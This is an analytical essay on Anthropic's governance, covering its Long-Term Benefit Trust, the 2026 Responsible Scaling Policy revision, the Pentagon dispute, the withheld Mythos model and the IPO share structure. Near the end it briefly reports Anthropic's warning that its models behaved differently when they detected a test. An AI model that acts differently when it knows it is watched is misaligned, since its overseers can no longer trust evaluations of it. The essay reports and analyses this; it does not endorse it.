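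Anthropic answered some of the criticism. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google, two of its biggest investors, held no voting shares, so they could neither elect directors nor count towards a supermajority. The same was true of the Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. TIME also published the dates for the trust's second and third seats. Stein-Perlman said the dates resolved his worry about the timetable, but not his worry about investors. Anthropic also began listing its directors and trustees on a permanent web page, where it noted that Matheny and Christiano had left. But Israel did not say who did hold the votes, and Stein-Perlman could not work it out from public information.

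Some readers judged the trust's power by the investors' behaviour instead. One argued that Amazon and Google would never have put billions of dollars into a company whose trustees could make it stop for months or years, so the investors must have had more real power than the trust. Another replied that the investors may have thought a long pause unlikely. Investors in young companies often accept some risk of losing everything, and it would make sense for them to invest even if the trust was strong, provided they never expected it to act.

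The delayed appointments gave the critics better evidence. Stockholders had no need to override the trust while it left its own seats empty. According to Stein-Perlman, the trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce Kreps until the following May, soon after Stein-Perlman's article appeared. One reader suspected Anthropic of rushing the announcement to limit bad publicity. Stein-Perlman thought the timing was probably a coincidence, and vetting a director normally takes long enough that the appointment was probably under way before then. Neither explanation accounts for the eight-month delay or the later gaps.

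The trust's delays in choosing directors are easier to defend in 2023 and 2024 than in 2026. Anthropic had said that a young company works best with simple governance, and five busy trustees setting up a new institution might reasonably take months to make their first choice. By the summer of 2026, the trust was about three years old, Anthropic was preparing one of the largest listings in history, and the trust had lost its board majority because a seat was empty.

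Another reader suggested that the board itself might have little power over Anthropic's leaders and employees, which would make the dispute about documents less important. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority in November 2023 and still reversed their decision when the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees would first need their directors to act, and those directors could then face the same threat.

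## Anthropic's decisions when safety and business conflicted

In early 2026 Anthropic made three decisions in which caution could cost it money. It gave up a promise to pause if its models became too dangerous, refused terms that the US Department of Defense demanded, and withheld a new model from general sale. It made all three before 14 April, when directors chosen by the trust first became a majority of the board, so those directors could not have forced any of the decisions through by outvoting the others.

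### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each level would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, it also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

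Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy argues that the overall danger from AI depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

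The two lists differ most for the most powerful systems. For AI that could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even the best-equipped attackers could not steal or misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It could complete all of this substantial work and still be unable to make the case it recommends.

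Anthropic would still delay in some circumstances, which depend on a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Has Anthropic promised to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
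| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| Several developers are close together and at least one is careless | No |

The last row describes the race people usually have in mind when they worry about commercial pressure. If even one rival is careless, Anthropic is no longer bound by any promise to wait.

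Anthropic's reasoning is partly sound, because one company cannot control the total risk. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them will slow down. Anthropic also gave up the promise even though, by its own account, the situation it feared, in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, the funder who joined OpenAI's board in 2017 and now works at Anthropic, had argued for the new approach and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when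 doing so would be dangerous.

If Karnofsky is right about the earlier wording, the promise was never absolute. But if a promise lapses when rivals don't match it, it offers little protection in a race, when outsiders would most want that protection.

A pause could have been very expensive. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and that by October it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Anthropic could have kept selling its existing models during a pause, but customers might have moved to a rival with a newer one, and most of the computing bills would presumably still have come due. Anthropic did not cite money as a reason for the change, but the change freed it from a promise that was becoming more expensive to keep as the company grew.

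### What the new policy lets trustees do

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board then approves them "in consultation with" the trustees. Anthropic says these governance rules are similar to the previous ones, so the directors very probably approved the February change after hearing from the trustees. The trustees had no vote, and their advice does not appear to be public.

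Version 3.0 also gave the trustees something close to a veto in one situation. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Normally Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any resulting plans, and tell the board and the trustees afterward. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger its rivals already pose, both the board and the trustees must approve the report.

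Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help a skilled team make a biological weapon. Managers can approve the report themselves if they conclude that their safeguards are good enough. They need the trustees' consent if they conclude that the safeguards are inadequate but that a rival already sells something just as dangerous. The veto is sensible here because "someone else will do it anyway" is an easy excuse for a company under commercial pressure.

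The veto has two weaknesses. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether the comparison with rivals matters enough to require the trustees' approval. Managers who expected the trustees to refuse would have a reason to justify their decision on other grounds. The board also only has to consult the trustees before removing the veto, and the trustees could stop it only by replacing directors.

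The trustees can also trigger an outside review. Anthropic must get one whenever a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The trustees are among those who can decide that the omissions meet this test. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms but not confidential details.

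### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

On 24 February, the day the new policy took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, to discuss what the military could do with Claude. The best account of their dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that were mostly undisputed.

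American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic could not enforce the two bans by technical means or directly see how the department used its models, so it relied on the contract.

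In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued in emails to a senior official that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

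Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors and from other federal agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

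Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

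The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The growth rate that Mowshowitz gives implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, so $200 million was less than two days' sales. The wider ban was far more serious. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and would be "almost impossible to reverse", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao had a reason to emphasize the damage, because he wanted the judge to block the measures. But a company that sells to large businesses could plausibly lose billions if every customer with a defense contract had to leave.

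Most of that loss does not seem to have happened. Lin suspended most of the measures in March, and in August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. Her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reports. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend another designation, made under a separate procurement law. But Anthropic did lose much of its military business. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). After the August ruling, Anthropic said it remained focused on "working productively with the government", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

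Of the three decisions, this is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a large commercial risk for its principles. Amodei knew about the threatened blacklisting when he refused, and he could not have known that a court would block it. The principle was fairly narrow, though. Anthropic had conceded nearly everything else, and it argued partly that the product was not reliable enough for the job, as an ordinary manufacturer might. The refusal also concerned how a customer could use a model, so it is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would stop developing one.

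Lin's account of the negotiations names Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, but not the trustees or any director other than Amodei. The trustees may have discussed the ultimatum privately, and the board probably did, given the sums involved.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, mainly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave access to participants in a program called Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) reports that defenders using Claude found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software.

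Anthropic gave up some revenue by doing this, but the amount is hard to estimate. It promised to cover the first $100 million of participants' costs, about a day's sales at the time. Early estimates put Mythos's later price at roughly five times that of its predecessor, Opus, and some ordinary customers might have paid a premium as well. But Fortune (2026) suggested that Mythos might also have been too expensive to run for a mass market in its existing form. If so, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to, because it could not have served many more customers profitably.

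Anthropic also faced less competitive pressure than it might have. OpenAI was reportedly planning a similar limited rollout for a product with advanced cybersecurity abilities, so customers shut out of Mythos could not readily buy an equivalent from OpenAI. Mythos may also have improved Anthropic's position with the government. Lin noted that by August, officials who had blacklisted the company were discussing working with it on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

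Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, decisions like this normally belong to management. Kahn reports that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks, so they may well have encouraged the limited release. But there is no public sign that Amodei wanted a wider release and gave way. Mythos is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic will hold back a finished model when the danger is concrete and the cost uncertain, but not that the trustees could have held it back against his wishes.

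### Did the trust make a difference?

Anthropic described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee (Anthropic, 2026). To judge whether it is one, outsiders would need to know what happens when the trustees and managers disagree.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that the people in charge were willing to accept the consequences, but not whether the trustees can reliably get their way when managers disagree. If the founders, directors and trustees all wanted to refuse, the company would have refused even if its managers could ignore the trustees. Such agreement is to be expected, because Anthropic's board chose the first trustees and its managers have a say in choosing new ones.

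The decision to drop the pause promise is more awkward for the trust's supporters, because it loosened a limit on the company. The trustees may have accepted management's view that pausing alone could do more harm than good, or they may have opposed the change without success. Without knowing which, outsiders cannot tell whether to question the trustees' judgment or their influence.

There appears to be no public case of the trust overruling Anthropic's management. That would be stronger evidence that the trust is weak if its board majority had lasted longer than 38 days. Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy three more times in spring 2026, on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, but only the 29 April version took effect during those 38 days. The trustees may also have changed decisions privately, or managers may have dropped plans that they expected the trustees to dislike.

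None of this answers the objection in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had never publicly demonstrated that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Investors had good reason to worry about the Pentagon dispute, but there is no known case in which stockholders tried to stop Amodei and the trustees protected his decision. The new approval rule for Risk Reports could eventually provide better evidence of the trust's power, for example if the trustees refused to approve a report and Anthropic then delayed a model.

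### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026).

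The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Some may want it to stop, while others may only object to it presenting itself as the responsible company. So the number of signatures is better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular remedy.

Anthropic's prospectus is evidence for the main charge against the company. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It would be hard to describe such a plan as reluctant participation in a race, though a prospectus has to warn investors about anything that could hurt the business, which may explain some of the emphasis on competition. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness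 to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic had already published its answer to the criticism about pausing. It argues that stopping alone could hand the lead to less careful developers, so it supports slowing down only if its rivals do the same. Its promise to wait when it has a clear lead is a limited exception. Mowshowitz reports that in the prospectus Anthropic offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but said the other measures for pacing AI development would have to apply across the industry.

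In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would bind both Anthropic and its American competitors. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. His position is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning in February, and supporting rules that would also slow his own company gives him some credibility. But it does not fully answer the charge that Anthropic is racing, because the company intends to keep up with its rivals until such a law passes.

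Even a strict American law would leave Anthropic with foreign competitors. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that competition from China, including openly available models with fewer restrictions, could lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider some of their safeguards. She expects the real test of Anthropic's public benefit commitment to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

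## Founder and employee votes after Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and they closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. This figure is higher presumably because it includes extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy.

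The new shareholders have almost no say in running Anthropic. The seven founders control general shareholder votes, and the trust chooses most of the board, though the founders have some influence over one of its choices. Before the listing, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

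### Five classes of stock

The cover page of Anthropic's October registration statement describes five classes of common stock. Only Class A was for sale.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Full | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
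| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes the Class T directors |

Anthropic's Class N stock is held by investors and has no votes. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, which has a vote, when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. OpenAI's Class N stock is unrelated and gives the OpenAI nonprofit control of its business.

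The Class F and Class T shares have power over different decisions. The founders' 50.1% counts in electing three of the seven directors and in other general matters, such as shareholder proposals, but not in electing the four Class T directors.

### How the founders cast 50.1% of the votes

The Class F share's votes increase with the number of Class A votes. If there were 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 11.04 billion. Anthropic can therefore keep raising money without reducing the founders' majority.

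According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company. They have promised to give away 80% of their stock, but a founder can give away as much as 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. Each founder's remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the offer price. If all seven kept only 2%, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control more than half of the general votes.

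The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F share's votes, so four of the seven are enough. If there is no majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favor of a merger, 60% of the Class F votes also go to the merger, and it gets 60% overall. A deadlock among the founders leaves the decision to the Class A holders, even if the dispute is about the company's mission.

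A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters report on a September draft of the filing, carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). As founders leave, fewer people control the vote, and when only three remain, two of them can cast 50.1% of the vote.

The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The September draft also counted founders' successors, which would let the share last longer if Anthropic kept that wording. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms. Outside shareholders would have more influence over three seats, but only as each group came up for election. They still could not elect a majority, because the trust's share does not expire.

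### The trust's fourth seat

On the cover page, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors. The word "generally" is important, because one of the four seats has an extra condition. The Associated Press gives the most detailed account of how it works:

1. The trust elects and removes three directors without anyone's permission.
2. It nominates a fourth, who can take the seat only if the board's nominating committee consents.
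3. It also needs the committee's consent to remove that fourth director.
4. The holders of Class F and Class A stock elect the other three directors, so the founders decide who they are.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, also describes the proposed charter's extra approval requirements for one board seat. The trust can fill three of the seven seats by itself, one short of a majority, so the common statement that it elects a majority of the board is incomplete.

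Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board and sits on the nominating committee. The Associated Press reports that the founders are expected to control the committee. They could use it to refuse a nominee who seemed likely to oppose management. They could also protect a sitting fourth director who had lost the trustees' support.

But the rule does not let the committee choose the fourth director or remove one whom the trust wants to keep. Once in office, that director may be the most independent member of the board, because neither the trustees nor the committee can get a replacement without the other's agreement. This independence would be weaker if the director needed new consent at every election.

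The listing seems to have shifted power on the board from the trust and investors to the founders. The founders now control the seat that preferred investors used to fill, and their committee has a veto over one of the trust's seats. Under the pre-listing charter that loops described, none of the trust's four seats was subject to such a veto.

One of the trust's seats was still empty in early October. If that is the seat with the extra condition, the trustees waited too long to fill it without meeting that condition.

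### What employees vote on

Class E stock gives employees votes but no share of the profits, which they can get only through other stock. Published accounts differ on what the votes are for. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026), written a month before the public filing, reported plans for employees to cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes votes on "specified protections". According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

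These accounts are compatible if the employees' main role is to approve or block changes to the protections in Anthropic's structure, including the trust's powers. That would make Class E a successor to the "failsafe" of 2023. None of the accounts states what majority the employees would need, and the Associated Press does not mention employees when it describes the fourth seat. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that employees vote on the trust's nominees.

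The arrangement gives staff a formal role in a dispute over control, a role OpenAI's employees lacked when they helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal. It also limits the founders, who apparently cannot overrule the trust by themselves.

### Three possible disputes

If outside shareholders wanted faster releases, they could pass a resolution only if the founders agreed with them or were deadlocked, because the founders hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

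Shareholders would also struggle to use the courts. Anyone with $2 million of stock owns enough to challenge how directors balance profit against the public benefit, but courts give directors wide latitude. Suing to enforce the trust's terms is much harder. Sharma reports that the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed in October after keeping it private for years, requires a shareholder or group to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and throughout the lawsuit. That total excludes the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. If half of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares are Class A, a 10% holding would cost about $70 billion at the offer price. An investor who first bought at the listing could not qualify before November 2027. The founders' company has a separate right to enforce the trust without meeting the threshold.

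Investors could put more pressure on Anthropic by refusing to fund it. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing and about $800 billion of computing commitments. The $117 billion from the listing would bring its cash to about $248 billion, less than a third of those commitments. Future sales will pay for some of the rest, but Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power, so it may have to raise money again. If delayed releases lowered the share price, selling new shares would bring in less.

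Some suppliers are also investors and lenders. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the listing, and that the further financing Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic financing, bought about $1 billion. Companies like these can influence Anthropic through the terms of their next contract, and no class of stock prevents this.

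If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, they could not dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. According to Popular AI, Anthropic's filing also denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade at least four of the seven directors, or enough of those allowed to vote. The three directors they choose freely and the fourth Class T director would be enough.

If the fourth director refused, the trustees could not replace that person without the consent of the committee that includes Amodei's sister, Daniela. Amodei would probably have to abstain from a vote on his own job, which would leave three votes on each side. A tied motion to dismiss him would normally fail. If conflict-of-interest rules also required Daniela Amodei to abstain, the three other trust-elected directors would win by 3 to 2.

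Amodei might keep some power even if he were dismissed as chief executive. The founders could keep him on the board, because they control the election of three directors. He might also keep his vote on how to use the Class F share, because the grounds Reuters listed for losing membership of Founder LLC do not include dismissal without cause. The new chief executive would then answer to a board that included Amodei, and would need the founders' support in any shareholder vote.

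If the founders and employees oppose a director whom the trustees have chosen for one of their three unrestricted seats, neither the nominating committee nor the Class F share can block the appointment. If the trustees' choice is for the fourth seat, the committee can refuse it without consulting employees.

To stop an appointment to an unrestricted seat, the founders and employees would have to use their combined power over the trust. Using that power is probably too slow and drastic for one appointment. Stokel-Walker reports that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. The trustees might still avoid a controversial choice if they expected the founders and employees to unite against it.

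It is hard to predict which side employees would take. Many joined a company that promised to be careful, and might support a director who wanted to delay a dangerous model. They may also own stock that would lose value after a delay. If the dispute became a choice between the trustees and a popular chief executive, loyalty to the executive could matter more than safety or the value of their stock.

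### Protection from the market or from the trust?

The Class F share protects the founders against investors who want Anthropic to abandon its mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* argues that without it, the founders' economic stake would give them only a limited voice after the listing. The share leaves outsiders without a majority of the votes, so they can neither win an ordinary shareholder vote to sell the company nor make it give up its PBC status. The trust could not provide this protection alone, because its stock has no vote on general matters.

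Special founder shares are common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version gives one person less control than most, because Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him. This offers some protection against one reckless executive, but it is less useful if the whole group makes the same mistake, and the seven founders have worked together closely since they left OpenAI.

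The nominating committee's veto over the fourth seat is harder to defend as protection from the market, because outside shareholders have no vote on any Class T director. The veto restricts only the trust, as does the joint power of founders and employees to overrule the trustees.

The best defense of these limits is that the trustees need supervision too. They elect their own successors and have no financial stake to lose if they make a bad decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five such people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders know far more about AI than most of the trustees do, and they could stop a rash majority from handing the company to someone unsuitable.

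This is a reasonable argument for having a check, but not for giving most of the control over it to the people the trust is supposed to supervise. The founders could have given the veto to an outside body or to directors who did not work for Anthropic. The current structure protects the mission well while the founders and the trust agree, but it protects management if there is a dispute between them. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees who object to the directors' decisions would have to go through the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

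### What Anthropic told investors about profit

In the September draft, Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of Class A stock. Because the warning covers long-term losses, investors cannot assume that every sacrifice for safety will eventually increase profit. The warning does not commit Anthropic to giving up profit, but it will make it harder for a shareholder who loses money on a delayed model to claim in court that the company hid the risk.

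In the letter that opens the prospectus, the founders wrote that Anthropic had held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (Gadinis, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, which might have sold well, to save its computing power for research and safety. That choice is weaker evidence that Anthropic gave up profit for safety, because a company short of computing power might skip a side business anyway.

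Gadinis points out that caution is also part of Anthropic's sales pitch. Its biggest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which want a predictable product. Anthropic has also promised to keep Claude free of advertising, so it has less reason than an ad-funded company to make its chatbot as engaging as possible. For much of its business, then, investors may not have to choose between safety and profit. The governance structure matters most when a safeguard costs more than customers will pay for it.

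### Who judges the public benefit

In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery sharpened the legal contrast between public benefit corporations (PBCs) and ordinary companies in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Gadinis quotes the court as saying that directors of a traditional corporation must focus solely on stockholders' wealth, while those of a PBC "must balance" it with other interests. Anthropic's directors can therefore defend a costly delay more easily than an ordinary competitor's directors could, though the court did not specify when a delay is required.

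Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Its directors can count an early release as a public benefit if they believe a new model could help cure cancer, or a delay as one if they believe it could help someone build a weapon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not ask the right questions about what the public benefit is.

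Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The gift could fund excellent charities, but it would not prevent Anthropic from releasing a model too early.

The filing does not make clear who has the final say on a disputed release. Sharma reports that a specialist team examines each model's hacking abilities before release, and that Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model or restrict access. A board committee helps oversee safety, but Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. Sharma recommends that companies name the person who can order a pause, budget for a 90-day delay before approving a launch, and set penalties for managers who bypass the rules.

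Gadinis is most concerned about whether outsiders would learn of a failure. Anthropic warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every use of them. It also said it could lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis expects the listing to help somewhat, because a public company has to disclose more and answer more questions from investors. Investors may therefore be able to find out what the founders decided, although they cannot outvote them.

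## Why control rights on paper were or were not used

A right to dismiss a chief executive or halt a release is useful only if the people who hold it know when to use it, want to use it, and can bear the consequences. Legal scholars who write about OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated on the consequences, because employees and suppliers can punish a board that acts. But directors may also stay passive because they know only what managers tell them, or because they see the business much as managers do. The right reform depends on the cause, since a board that fears a walkout needs different help from one that never hears about the problem.

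### Amoral drift and superstakeholders

In 2017 Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their reasoning. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to raise the company's profits by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution sells anyway, because she knows her few shares won't decide the outcome and so doesn't feel responsible for it. Directors who want to keep control must then raise profits by polluting before a bidder can. Some will do so even without a bidder, because they wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize shareholder value.

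Hart and Zingales suggested taking power away from ordinary shareholders, for example through shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the shareholders these structures guard against are less dangerous than "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with very large stakes in the company's future profits. Unhappy superstakeholders can stop the company's work, rather than just sell their shares as an investor might. Startups create superstakeholders because they are short of cash and pay in stock instead. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

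Roberto Tallarita, now at Harvard Law School, was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies, in a Harvard Business Review article of December 2023. Matteo Gatti reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work. In Gatti's account, Tallarita makes three main arguments:

- By hiring Altman and his colleagues, Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Any tightly constrained company has this weakness if its people can take their knowledge somewhere less constrained.
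- Even if lawyers wrote a perfect contract against pursuing profit, investors would prefer companies that left the question open, so the constrained company would fall behind.
- Corporate law handles surprises by giving someone the right to decide what happens to an asset. That right is worth little if the asset is an AI system that nobody can switch off.

He concludes that governments will have to impose controls like those on nuclear and biological materials.

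Tallarita's first argument fits the events of November 2023 very well. His second looks weaker after Anthropic's record stock market listing, in which investors bought shares that gave them almost no say in how the company is run. But he was writing about a company that truly could not pursue profit, whereas Anthropic can. Its investors may have expected the founders and trustees to let it make a lot of money.

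The superstakeholder theory has a mixed record too. When OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, employees with a share sale at risk threatened to leave, as the theory would predict. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, yet no staff revolt is known to have followed. In that case, the chief executive led the refusal. Employees who own stock may be more likely to follow a leader they trust than to push for profit in every dispute. Two episodes can't settle that, but they suggest that an arrangement designed only to restrain greed would miss part of the problem.

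### A bargaining example

A board can have every legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to threaten dismissal convincingly. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and its directors believe that the chief executive is hiding risks from them. They would give up as much as $20 billion of the company's value to remove him. Dismissing him would cost the company $5 billion if the staff stayed, but $85 billion if most of them followed him to the firm that supplies the company's computers.

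Let p be the chance that the staff leave and L the loss in billions of dollars if they do. The expected cost of dismissing him is p × L + (1 − p) × 5. Dismissal makes sense for the directors only if this cost is less than $20 billion.

| Situation | Chance that staff leave | Loss if they leave | Expected cost of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 90% | $85 billion | $77 billion |
| Staff hold less stock | 50% | $85 billion | $45 billion |
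| The company has secured its computing | 60% | $55 billion | $35 billion |
| A respected successor is ready to start | 40% | $85 billion | $37 billion |
| All three | 10% | $55 billion | $10 billion |

"Secured" here means a long contract that the supplier cannot cancel over a change of leadership and that bars it from hiring the staff as a group. Any one of the three measures cuts the loss by roughly half, which still leaves the board better off backing down, but with all three in place the board can go ahead.

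The answer also depends on how serious the danger is. If the directors had proof of something alarming and were willing to sacrifice $40 billion, either secured computing or a prepared successor would be enough on its own. Clear proof might also persuade some staff to stay, which would lower p further.

The chief executive can also work out that dismissing him would cost $77 billion. If he does, he can ignore the directors' questions for years without anyone calling a vote, and the board will have lost much of its power long before a crisis makes the loss visible.

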